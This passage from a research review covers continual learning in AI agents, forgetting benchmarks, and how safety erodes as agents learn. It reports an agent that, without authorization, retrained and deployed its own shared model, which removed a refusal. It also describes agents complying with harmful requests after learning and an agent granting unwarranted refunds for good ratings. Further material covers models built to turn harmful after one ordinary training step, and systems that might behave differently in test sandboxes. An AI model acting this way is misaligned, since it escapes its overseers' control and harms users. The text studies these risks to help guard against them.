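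Backward transfer is also an average, so a gain on one old task can offset a loss on another. This matters if one of the tasks is refusing harmful requests, because no improvement in coding would make up for a loss there. Filling in the whole table also takes T² measurements for T tasks. Yang and colleagues need fewer because they repeatedly test a single probe task while the system works through others.

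### Catastrophic forgetting

Researchers call a large negative backward transfer catastrophic forgetting, and have known about it in neural networks since 1989. It happens because many tasks share the same weights, so training on a new task can overwrite what an old one needs. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits in 20 tasks, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. After one pass through the data, the network reached 83% accuracy when the tasks were shuffled together and 53% when they came in sequence. With five passes per task, shuffled accuracy rose to 89%, but sequential accuracy fell to 43% because the network forgot more of the earlier tasks, with a backward transfer of −40 points.

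In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derive how much a small update increases error on old tasks. They assume that this error is at a local minimum before the update. Training then takes a step −ηg, where g is the gradient of the new task's error and η is a small number. The error on old tasks rises by about ½η²·gᵀHg, where H describes how sharply that error curves upward in each direction. The increase therefore depends on the update's direction as well as its size, and a large change can be harmless if the old tasks are insensitive to it.

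Agents can forget even when their model's weights are frozen. Yang and colleagues tested eight agents that all used the same frozen model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but stored experience differently. Some looked up records of past tasks, while others kept rules or reusable skills. After five helpful warm-up tasks, each agent worked through 100 coding tasks and returned at intervals to a probe task. When most of the 100 tasks were interfering, every agent ended 0.8 to 14.3 points below its warm-up score on the probe. Even when most were helpful, five of the eight drifted below it. The agents still had their stored records but were retrieving the wrong ones. A filter that checked each record against the current task before the agent used it reduced forgetting in every condition tested.

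The order of tasks can also decide which system looks best. In a preliminary experiment, Yang and colleagues gave four agents the same 50 tasks in two orders. The agent with the highest average score in one order came last in the other. A ranking from a single order is therefore weak evidence about how the systems would compare for users whose tasks arrive in another order.

Agents that rewrite their own procedures can forget too. Yu and colleagues let an agent revise its workflow after failures on hard customer-service tasks. It kept adding validation steps, which eventually made it reject acceptable actions and give up on tasks it could have finished. It then solved 41.8% of the simple tasks, compared with 52.8% for a version that had to preserve the core of the original workflow. That version also did better on the hard tasks.

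### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (2026), led by Asawa, is the most direct test of whether experience helps a system. It has 301 tasks in six sequences, and experts in each field checked that a system could learn something useful while working through them.

| Domain | Sequence | What a system can discover |
|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels exist, including those silent at the moment |
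| Software repair | 19 bugs in two projects | Where the code and its tests are |
| Disease studies | 20 datasets on an invented illness | Which traits predict survival across differently coded studies |
| Database queries | 40 questions | The undocumented layout of the tables |
| Poker | 120 hands | Each opponent's fixed weaknesses |
| Sales forecasting | 12 years at three shops | Growth rates that hold across shops and products |

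Each system goes through a sequence of tasks twice. In the stateful run, it can keep any information from one task to the next. In the stateless run, the tester resets it after every task. The gain on a task is the stateful score minus the stateless score, so the gain on the fifth task shows how much the first four helped. Because both runs use the same model on the same tasks, the subtraction removes the effects of the model's starting ability and the task's difficulty.

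To compare domains, the researchers divide the gain from memory by the largest possible gain. If a system scores 0.4 without memory and 0.55 with it, and a perfect score is 1, its normalized gain is 0.15 / 0.6 = 25%.

The evaluation covered twelve combinations of a model and a method for retaining experience. The simplest method puts the full history of earlier tasks into the model's context. Others have the model write in a notepad, retrieve stored facts (Mem0) or edit a playbook of advice (ACE). Claude Code and Codex are coding agents with their own ways of managing context. In the table, a reward of zero means performance equal to that of GPT-5.4 without memory, and the cost is for one run through all six sequences.

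| System | Model | Normalized gain (%) | Normalized reward (%) | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 22.3 | 30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 19.0 | 38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 15.1 | 18.3 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 | 18.4 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | 10.2 | 49.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 3.5 | 31.5 |
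| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 ± 3.8 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | 6.6 | 27.2 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 ± 3.0 | −0.2 | 13.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 4.6 | 62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 8.0 | 14.3 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 ± 3.8 | −5.6 | 15.2 |

Every system improved on average, but the best got only a quarter of the possible improvement. Keeping the full history worked at least as well as using the dedicated memory tools, and the most expensive system was among the weakest. On the radio scans, GPT-5.4 with its full history raised its total score from 19.8 to 46.2 out of 90, while the same model with ACE's playbook gained 0.02.

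The ranking at the top is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The intervals also omit some random variation, since the researchers ran each stateless baseline only once. The sequences are short enough that keeping a full history is practical, and Asawa expects that longer sequences might expose the limits of doing so.

The models came out between December 2025 and April 2026, and stronger ones have since replaced them. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard still lists only these twelve systems, although the same site ranks newer models such as Fable 5.2 on other tests. So the percentages don't show how well today's best models learn.

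### When the environment changes

Halfway through the database questions, the researchers add a column of updated prices but leave the old one in place, split a date column in two, and rename a table that a new one has replaced. Asawa says the system is told about this migration and told when its answers are wrong. It has to work out which of its notes are out of date and keep using the others. The poker task instead brings back an opponent after a different one has played, which tests whether the system can still use what it learned earlier.

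The researchers divide each system's gain into two parts. Stability is the gain on the first task after a change in conditions, when the system has only older experience to use. Plasticity is the gain on the tasks that follow, once it has seen the new conditions. GPT-5.4 with its full history and GPT-5.4 with ACE showed almost no stability. They improved through repeated exposure to the same conditions, and their performance fell when conditions changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried over the most from earlier experience but adapted less well to new information.

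The transcripts include failures of both kinds. In the sales sequence, one agent decided it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York and forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. Its score fell from 0.945 to 0.936. It then forecast growth of about 16% a year, reaching 580, apparently having dropped its earlier view. In the disease studies, an agent had useful notes from previous datasets but decided that 28 of the 36 patient groups it was asked about came from another study. It gave the same survival estimate for all 28, and its score was close to that of a naive guess.

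### High scores without learning

The disease studies also show that a system can score well without learning. GPT-5.4 with its full history had the highest total of any system, 0.957, but its gain was −0.037, which is indistinguishable from zero, so it would have done as well with no memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the lowest total, −0.784, and the largest gain, 0.795. GPT-5.4 is the better choice for this job, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 is more relevant to the study of learning.

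Gain can overstate how well a system learns if its stateless version does badly. In the database sequence, the stateless version of the top-ranked system often scored zero, so part of the system's gain came from avoiding failures. Asawa therefore recommends looking at gain, reward and cost together.

Averages across domains need the same caution. The notepad version of Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an overall gain of 18.2%, which combines a large benefit in sales forecasting with serious harm in poker. It achieved 75% of the possible gain in sales forecasting. In poker, it won 317 big blinds (the game's standard betting unit) when the tester reset it after each hand, but only 115 when it kept its notes.

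*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a newer and larger test, leaves out the stateless run. It has 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another, and a system must pass each level to reach the next. The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the levels when it could revise failed work once after feedback. It completed all five levels in 23.33% of the tasks.

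These results measure professional work well, but it is unclear how much they measure learning. The systems kept their notes throughout, and the paper acknowledges that only a matched run with resets would show what those notes contributed. The steep fall from level to level is not evidence of poor learning either, because a system with a constant 80% chance of passing each level would complete all five only 33% of the time.

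### What outsiders can run on closed models

Outsiders can do all of this with closed models as long as the learning happens in context or in a memory they control. The tester stores the history or notes, sends them with each request, and can delete them for the stateless run. *Continual Learning Bench* tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google this way. The main risk is that the provider points an alias at a new snapshot between the two runs, because the tester would then mistake the difference between the models for learning. If the provider stores the memory, the tester also has to trust that deleting a record removes its influence.

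Learning through weights is harder for outsiders to measure in a closed model. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) suggests finding where an improvement is stored by clearing the context, removing records or restoring the old weights, and checking whether the improvement disappears. Outsiders cannot restore the old weights, and they can fill in the accuracy table only if they happen to test the model after every update. The weights of Cursor's Composer have changed as often as every five hours, so outsiders would get only scattered rows of the table and have no stateless run to compare them with. Their test questions might also become training data.

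*Continual Learning Bench* did not test any system that learns by updating its weights, so the evidence on weight updates comes from open-weight models. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a small model by current standards. Each method taught the model tool use, then financial questions, then biology. GEPA, which only rewrites the prompt, improved the financial score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Only one method, which changed the weights while keeping the model close to its previous answers, finished at or above the original model on all three subjects.

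The researchers also taught the model facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, and checked whether it still knew the facts that had stayed the same. The methods that had best retained old knowledge struggled to replace outdated facts. Reinforcement learning adapted better but was sensitive to errors in the reward. Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model, so customers could run a version of these experiments. This would measure how the model responds to the customer's data, but not the effects of the provider's own updates, which depend on data and rewards that the customer never sees.

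## How safety behaviour changes as systems learn from their own experience

An evaluator can treat refusing harmful requests as another old task in the accuracy table and check whether a system still does it after learning other things. The evaluator usually gives the system a fixed set of harmful requests, lets it learn from ordinary tasks, switches learning off, and gives it the same requests again. If S(z) is the share of those requests that a system in state z handles safely, the change in this share after k rounds of learning is S(zₖ) − S(z₀). Repeating the test at intervals shows whether safety declines gradually or suddenly.

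Learning has to be off during the test because the system would otherwise learn from the test requests. If it declined a hundred of them with its memory on, it would store a hundred refusals, and the next measurement would partly reflect the effect of the first test.

Researchers usually report the refusal rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the system declines, and the attack success rate, which is the share it carries out. They use the term "attack success rate" even when a user simply asks for something harmful, without any attack. The two rates need not add up to 100%, since a system can try to help and fail.

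### Training on self-made tasks

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) define misevolution as self-improvement that leads to harm or other unintended results. They describe an agent as four parts that can change: the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow (the steps the agent follows). After each task, an update function revises one or more of these parts, using a record of what the agent did and the feedback it got. Designers look for the function that gives the highest total performance over many tasks. That total normally includes no term for safety, so an update that weakens refusals doesn't lower it as long as the agent keeps completing its tasks.

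Shao and colleagues studied changes to weights using Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them, and trains on the results. They tested versions built on Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 14 billion weights, and every version was less safe after the training. They then ran the training themselves on two of the 7-billion-weight models for 200 steps. Every 10 steps, they measured the share of safe answers on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and found that safety declined gradually. This can happen even when the problems a model sets itself contain nothing openly harmful.

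Larger and more practical systems also became less safe. One was a version of Llama 3.1 70B that had trained on planning tasks in generated environments. Another was SEAgent, which operates a computer and practises tasks it recently failed. Before this practice, SEAgent explicitly refused harmful or biased instructions and avoided clicking on phishing sites, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and no longer avoided the sites.

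The gradual decline is hard to interpret for two reasons. One of the two models in the 200-step runs was a base model, which has not been through the chat training that teaches an assistant to refuse, so it had less safety behaviour to lose than a commercial chatbot. The runs also don't separate the effect of self-made tasks from the effect of training on code in general. A parallel run on human-written coding problems would help separate them. If it produced the same decline, the cause would be fine-tuning itself, regardless of who wrote the tasks.

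### Safety loss through memory

An agent can also become less safe even if its weights don't change. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, running on the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder, work on real software bugs for three rounds and draw strategies from its attempts. They then put those strategies in its context and asked it for harmful code.

| | Refused | Completed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
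| Before learning | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0% |
| After three rounds | 54.4% | 20.6% | 25% |

The last column is the remainder. The refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points, but the completion rate rose by only 20. The refusal rate better reflects how the agent's willingness changed, while the completion rate is closer to the harm it could do.

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues studied actions that earn the agent good ratings but fail the user. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each containing a record of past actions with the feedback they had earned, followed by a new request. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered only reassurance and deep breathing to a user who had been shot. The seven models tested gave unsafe answers 71.8% of the time on average with the records, and never without them.

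People wrote these records for the experiment, so the 71.8% measures how readily a model follows a bad precedent and is weak evidence about how often real use would create one. Shao and colleagues partly filled that gap by simulating 100 rounds of customer service and testing the agent on ten requests after every ten rounds. The agent's behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund after round 50 and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with success. The test is coarse, since each request moves the score by ten points, but an evaluator who had stopped at round 50 would have reported a stable system.

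### When all the experience is harmless

Worryingly, agents can go wrong even without learning from bad examples. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents learn only from harmless tasks, either using websites or doing chores in a simulated home. The agents stored short lessons from their work and retrieved the three most relevant at each step.

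The researchers used two kinds of memory. Agent Workflow Memory learns only from a fixed set of past tasks, while ReasoningBank keeps adding lessons as the agent works. The table shows attack success rates, where higher is worse, before and after learning with Agent Workflow Memory. BrowserART and Agent-SafetyBench test agents with harmful requests on the web.

| Model | BrowserART (%) | Agent-SafetyBench (%) | Harmful household tasks (%) |
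|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

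The change was in the same direction in all 21 comparisons, which matters more than any single result. The BrowserART scores are all whole numbers, which suggests about 100 test requests. If so, Claude's increase comes from only six of them. Several of the Agent-SafetyBench increases are around two points, too small to mean much individually.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the household test every 20 steps with ReasoningBank. Attack success rose sharply at the start and stayed high, and no model returned to its original level. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety was still declining. The two studies found three patterns that a single test after learning would not distinguish: a gradual decline in safety when weights changed, a sudden drop after one misleading rating, and an early, lasting rise in attack success.

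### What the stored lessons do

Zhao and colleagues read through cases in which retrieved lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one and sorted them by cause. In some, the lesson described a step that is harmless in most settings but dangerous in a few, such as lighting something in a home. In others, it gave a general routine, such as opening a container and placing an object inside. These lessons describe how to complete a task but not when to stop, which the researchers call an execution bias. Retrieving more lessons at a time made GPT-4o less safe, even though each lesson was harmless.

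In the remaining cases, the agent had sometimes already been trying to carry out the harmful request but had failed because its output was in the wrong format. The lesson fixed the format, which made the agent more competent, but its caution may not have changed at all. Such cases made up at most 17.4% of the total on BrowserART and between 17.9% and 38.9% on the household tasks, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest share.

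This also helps to explain why Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, has the lowest attack success rate on household tasks before learning, 15.6%, but the highest on BrowserART. It probably fails at many household tasks, including harmful ones, rather than being more careful in the home. An attack succeeds only if the system is both willing and able to carry it out, so a system that learns anything useful may score worse even if it refuses just as often. Reporting refusals separately, as Shao and colleagues did for their coding agent, avoids this problem.

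Zhao and colleagues tested whether prompt length alone could explain all the memory results, since lessons make the prompt longer and models tend to handle long prompts less well. They replaced the lessons with padding, an equal amount of descriptive detail added to the system's instructions. GPT-4o's attack success rate on BrowserART was 37% before learning, 51% with the lessons and 38% with the padding. Across the five models compared, lessons raised the BrowserART rate by 5 to 16 percentage points and padding raised it by 0 to 3. On household tasks, two models were slightly safer with the padding than before learning.

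That is good evidence against length as the main cause. The control is imperfect, because extra detail in the instructions may encourage a model to follow them. Padding with lessons from unrelated work would be a fairer match. The comparison also can't show that the lessons had to come from the agent's own experience. Notes with the same content from a human colleague might have done as much damage, in which case anyone who gives an agent a manual of successful procedures would face the same problem.

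Zhao and colleagues also estimated how much each part of the prompt influenced Qwen3-32B's output. They combined the model's attention weights with gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to each weight. The lessons kept a strong influence through all the layers, while the influence of the padding faded in the deeper ones. This supports the view that the model was using the lessons' content. But influence alone does not explain why the output became unsafe, since the lessons presumably had just as much influence on harmless tasks.

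### Tools and workflows

Agents can also build up a collection of tools. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive file. The second called for the same tool in a riskier setting, such as an archive that might contain a malicious file path. Across eight models, the second task went wrong an average of 65.5% of the time. Some of the tools had security holes from the start. Others were sound, but the agent used them without the checks the new setting required.

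Those failures show that agents reuse tools carelessly, but they do not show a decline. The 65.5% figure includes no comparison with agents that wrote new code for the second task, and those agents might also have left out the checks. The ranking of models is also doubtful, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest failure rate (56%) and was also the judge. In the customer-ratings experiment, where it shared the judging with a human, it was the most susceptible model.

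Agents also did badly at spotting hidden dangers in other people's code. Shao and colleagues created 371 samples by planting malicious code in copies of eight popular open-source projects, then asked agents to turn them into tools. The best of six models refused 7.28% of the time. This tests vigilance at one moment, but a learning agent that makes this mistake once keeps the tool and may use it for months.

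To test workflows, the researchers used AFlow, which searches for the sequence of steps that gives the best results on coding problems. After 20 rounds of search, the system's refusal rate on requests for harmful code had dropped from 36.3% to 5.6%, and its attack success rate had risen from 54.4% to 83.1%. The winning workflow looked innocuous. It wrote three answers and tended to select the most detailed one.

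Suppose each attempt has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, independently of the others, and the workflow refuses only when all three are refusals. The workflow would then refuse 0.363³, or 4.8%, of the time without any change in the model, which is close to the 5.6% observed. Real attempts at the same request are not independent, so the match may be partly luck. Still, evaluators who tested the model on its own would miss this drop in refusals, because the model's own refusal rate hadn't changed.

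### Attempts to preserve safety

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each route. For weights, they added a short round of safety training after the self-training. For the other routes, they used instructions to treat memories as references rather than rules, to judge whether a project is safe before making it a tool, and to consider safety when choosing between answers.

| What had changed | Measure | Without remedy | With remedy |
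|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Absolute-Zero, 7B base) | Safe answers | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory (coding agent) | Refusals | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory (40 written cases) | Unsafe answers | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Outside code (Qwen3-235B) | Refusals | 7.28% | 69.0% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Refusals | 5.6% | 13.1% |

None of the remedies for weights, memory or workflow restored safety to its level before learning. The large gain on outside code suggests that the model could recognise much of the malicious code but usually didn't look for it. Judging the instruction fairly would also require knowing how many safe projects it made the model reject.

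Agents did become overly cautious when Zhao and colleagues let them remember their refusals. The researchers mixed 50 harmful tasks into the learning and controlled what the agent stored about them. When it stored only the harmful tasks it had carried out, attack success kept rising. When it stored refusals, alone or alongside completed harmful tasks, attack success rose much less, but the agent also succeeded at fewer harmless tasks, which an evaluation of safety alone would have missed.

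The result is also the clearest sign that learning does not have to make a system less safe. The direction of the change depends on what the agent stores, and a memory that recorded why a request was dangerous might work better than one that recorded only that the agent had refused. When learning changes the model's weights, one possible safeguard is to keep the model close to its earlier answers, which protected its skills in the forgetting experiments. A natural next test would be to apply that constraint to a fixed set of refusals. Susceptibility also varied between models, and GPT-5 consistently had the lowest unsafe rate on the 40 written cases, though it still chose the harmful option in most of them.

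Automated judges scored most of these experiments. Using the same judge before and after learning cancels any constant bias, but it doesn't cancel a bias that depends on style, because learning often changes how a system writes. Zhao and colleagues report that scores from their judge, GPT-4o, correlated strongly with human annotations. A more serious limit is that developers have since replaced the commercial models in both studies, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size in current products.

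### An agent that retrained its own model

In these studies, the researchers had set up the learning. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the AI security company Irregular in September 2026, examined whether an agent would start the learning without being asked. The experiment used two copies of an open-weight model, both loaded from the same stored weights. One copy powered an application that translated plain English into a query language, and the other powered a coding agent that maintained the application.

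Irregular had invented the query language, so the application initially got every test query wrong. The company told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The instructions did not mention training, changing weights or deploying a new model. The agent decided that the shared model was causing the problem, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version, which then powered the application and every future copy of the agent.

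More capable models proposed fine-tuning even without any hint of it in the task or the code, but they completed the whole replacement less reliably. Models were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear way to fix the application's own code.

The replacement affected much more than the query language. Irregular showed that a model updated in this way could absorb sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the source. It also showed that the agent's training could remove a refusal the model had learned. Every service that used the shared model then had the same fault, including services unrelated to the original complaint.

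The set-up made retraining unusually attractive, because a model cannot know a newly invented language and the agent had the weights, the training tools and the power to deploy. The experiment therefore shows that routine maintenance can lead to an unauthorised change of model, but not how often this happens in real companies. The agent need not have been pursuing a goal of its own, since fine-tuning is a normal way to fix a model and nobody had told the agent not to do it. Irregular recommends deciding explicitly whether an agent may change the model at all, and requiring a separate evaluation and approval before anyone uses the changed model.

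Other researchers are building systems designed to change their own weights, as in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026). In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent works on tasks, pauses to study a record of its practice, and may then edit its weights before resuming. It can compare several possible edits with its current version on the same practice tasks. The only outside signal is whether the agent completed a task, which would not show whether an edit had made it less likely to refuse harmful requests. But the comparison is close to what a safety evaluator needs. An operator could add a fixed set of harmful requests to it and reject any edit that made the answers worse.

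### Repeating the experiments on closed models

The experiments with memory, tools and workflows need only a model's outputs. Shao and colleagues included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in theirs, and Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 through the companies' APIs. AFlow ran on an open-weight model, but it would work on a closed one. Because the evaluator stores the memory, they can easily pause the learning by saving a copy after every 20 tasks, testing the agent with that copy, and throwing away anything the test adds.

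A memory feature that the provider runs is harder to test. If the evaluator cannot copy the memory or make it read-only, each harmful request may be added to the memory. The evaluator can instead open many accounts, give them all the same history of ordinary tasks, and use each account for a single test request. This multiplies the cost, and it fails if the provider pools what it learns from different accounts.

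Experiments that change weights mostly require an open-weight model. Testing a model every 10 steps of self-training requires a copy from each of those steps, and the analysis of how lessons influenced Qwen3-32B required access to its internal values. Irregular's agent could replace its own model only because the weights were on a computer it could reach. Where a provider sells fine-tuning, a customer could have a closed model write and solve its own problems, fine-tune it on the results, and compare its refusals before and after. This would be a rough version of the self-training experiment, measured at far fewer points, and any safety filters in the provider's fine-tuning service could hide part of the effect.

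## Predicting how a learning system will behave later

Testing a system after every change works if there is only one system to test. Cursor can run its test suites on each version of Composer because all its users share the same model. Testing every change is much harder when each user's copy learns separately. If a million people use an assistant that revises its memory once a day, and a safety test takes ten minutes, testing every update would take 19 years of machine time for each day of use.

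Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose testing a sample of possible histories in advance and using the results to forecast what will happen to other copies. Some critics would prefer the traditional method from research on online learning, in which a system learns a few well-defined tasks and is tested after each step. Pacchiardi and colleagues answer that general-purpose systems have too many tasks and too many separate copies for this. Their answer is convincing for personal memories, but less so for a shared model like Composer, whose developer could add a fixed set of safety tests to every round.

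### Simulated histories

The first step is to decide what to measure. Pacchiardi and colleagues summarise a system's behaviour in a profile, b, made up of capabilities (what it can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). They use a profile because the system's full state, z, is too large to interpret and can't be compared with another system's. Psychologists similarly describe people by lasting traits rather than by their genes and past experiences.

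The profile has to include tendencies that seem unrelated to what the system is learning. In one case the paper cites, OpenAI rewarded a model for having a "Nerdy" personality, and it began to mention goblins more often. A profile also doesn't capture every source of danger, because a copy that has memorised a password or gained permission to use a new tool may be more dangerous even if its traits are the same.

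The evaluator then runs many copies of the system in a sandbox, a controlled test environment, and gives each one a long history of sessions. The evaluator can script the inputs, have simulated users react to the copy's answers, or let the copy choose its next task. Scripts make it easy to vary one condition at a time. Simulated users are more realistic, because what people ask next depends on the answer they just got. Each copy also receives feedback from fixed rules, a simulated person or its own reflection.

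The evaluator pauses learning at intervals, measures the system's profile, and then lets learning resume. The intervals should not be too long, because a network can lose an old skill when it starts a new task and recover it before the next test. A capable system might also recognise the sandbox and behave differently there.

Finally, the evaluator uses these measurements to train a predictive monitor. The monitor learns to predict a copy's measured profile from its earlier state and the inputs it received in between. It does not need to model how the system works inside.

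In an invented example, two copies of an office assistant with a memory each go through 200 simulated sessions. Copy A's users accept its refusals, while copy B's users give its refusals bad ratings.

| | At release | After 100 sessions | After 200 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A: coding tasks solved | 60% | 66% | 70% |
| Copy A: harmful requests refused | 95% | 94% | 94% |
| Copy B: coding tasks solved | 60% | 67% | 72% |
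| Copy B: harmful requests refused | 95% | 89% | 75% |

Each copy provides two examples of the effect of another 100 sessions. Suppose a real customer's copy has completed 100 sessions, refuses 89% of harmful requests, and has a memory much like copy B's at that point. Its users are likely to keep giving refusals low ratings. The monitor forecasts a refusal rate of 76% after another 100 sessions, with a 90% chance that it will be between 66% and 84%. If the operator's minimum is 85%, this copy would pass a test today, but the operator has good reason to pause its learning.

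Those ranges are useful only if the monitor is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of its 90% ranges contain the later result. Four examples are too few to establish that, and a usable monitor would need far more histories, covering many kinds of user.

The simulated histories also show which profiles the system can reach and how often ordinary use leads to a bad one. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this information more important than forecasting for guarding against accidental drift, but they prioritize forecasting against deliberate manipulation because the operator has to notice a suspicious sequence of inputs as it happens.

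### A forecaster for learning in context

A working method for forecasting learning within a conversation already exists. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of an assistant answering yes-or-no questions in character, for instance as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. As the number of examples grew, the probability that the model would answer the next question in the same character rose slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off.

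Their formula treats the model as weighing two hypotheses, that the character applies (c) or that it does not (c′). After the model has seen the examples x, Bayes' rule gives

log odds of c = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)].

The first term is the model's initial leaning and the second is the evidence from the examples. This evidence grows in proportion to N^(1−α), where N is the number of examples and α is a constant fitted to the data, so each new example adds a little less than the one before. Converting log odds to a probability produces the S-shaped curve. If the log odds rise from −4 to −2 and then to 0, the probability goes from 2% to 12% and then to 50%. Evidence that builds up steadily can therefore cause a sudden change in behaviour, and the formula can predict when that change will happen.

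Bigelow and colleagues also steered the model, which in their formula changes its initial leaning. They fitted the formula at some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's behaviour at others. Across five characters, the average correlation between prediction and result was 0.98.

That result is impressive, but the task was fairly easy. All the examples pushed the model towards one habit, and the held-out tests used new steering strengths with characters the formula had already been fitted to. A high correlation also doesn't show that a forecast is calibrated, since predictions that were always ten points too low would still correlate perfectly with the outcomes. Forecasting the effect of a memory that accumulates months of mixed work is much harder.

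### Sensitivity and multiple end states

Forecasts rely on similar copies of a system continuing to behave similarly if they have similar experiences. This fails in a chaotic system, where the gap between two nearly identical states grows roughly as d(t) = d₀·e^(λt). Here d₀ is the initial gap and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive.

If a gap of 0.1 percentage points in refusal rate doubled every session, it would reach 10 points in less than seven sessions. Measuring the initial state ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about three sessions. Long-range weather forecasts fail for the same reason, even though meteorologists understand the equations well.

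Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that AI systems could plausibly be chaotic, but do not measure whether any are. Randomness in a system's answers would not remove the problem, and users' reactions could either dampen it or make it worse. A sudden change does not by itself show chaos. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, two copies that have seen slightly different numbers of examples can behave very differently on the steep part of the curve, but they behave alike again once both have passed it.

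A system may also have several stable end states, known as attractors. A Hopfield network, an early neural network that stores patterns, settles on one of them depending on where it starts. An evaluator who sees it settle on one pattern learns nothing about the others. A learning agent could get stuck in a similar way. The customer-service agent that came to associate refunds with high ratings might retrieve that lesson, grant another refund, get another high rating and store the lesson again. An attacker could push a system into such a state, and the bad behaviour might continue long after the attack.

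A single example can prove that a system is sensitive to small differences or has multiple end states. Two nearly identical copies that come to behave very differently show sensitivity, though the evaluator should repeat the run to check that one unlucky random answer didn't cause the difference. One history that leads to a new end state shows that there are multiple end states. No finite number of tests can rule out either problem, because a system could behave well in every history tested and badly in the next one.

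Tests can still put an upper bound on how common bad outcomes are. If an evaluator draws 1,000 histories at random from ordinary use and all of them end well, then with 95% confidence no more than about 0.3% of such histories end badly. Among a million users, a rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 bad copies. The calculation assumes that the simulated users resemble real ones, and it doesn't cover attackers, who don't choose their inputs at random.

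### Why good answers today are not a guarantee

Predicting an update's effect from a model's current answers would take much less work, but it cannot provide a guarantee when learning changes the weights. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is true even if the evaluator can ask unlimited questions.

The proof relies on different weights being able to produce exactly the same outputs. For example, the toy model f(x) = w₂·w₁·x gives the same outputs with weights of 1 and 1 as with weights of 10 and 0.1. In a training step, the change to each weight is proportional to the other weight, so a small step changes the output in proportion to w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. The same small training step therefore moves the second model's output about 50 times as far.

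The full proof replaces the matrix product W₂W₁ with (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁), which leaves every answer unchanged, and chooses A so that one training step on harmless data makes the model give a particular forbidden answer. A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden answers that can be hidden in a model this way can grow in proportion to its number of hidden parameters.

Bakman and colleagues also trained language models to be fragile, so that they answer safely at first but harmfully after one more training step on 32 ordinary instructions. The table gives the share of safe answers on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, for two versions of Llama 3.2 3B.

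| Version | Before the step | After a step on ordinary instructions | After a step on maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| Fragile | 95.4% | 8.5% | 92.3% |

The maths result shows how simulated histories can mislead an evaluator. Someone who tried only the maths update would have concluded that the fragile model was nearly as robust as the original.

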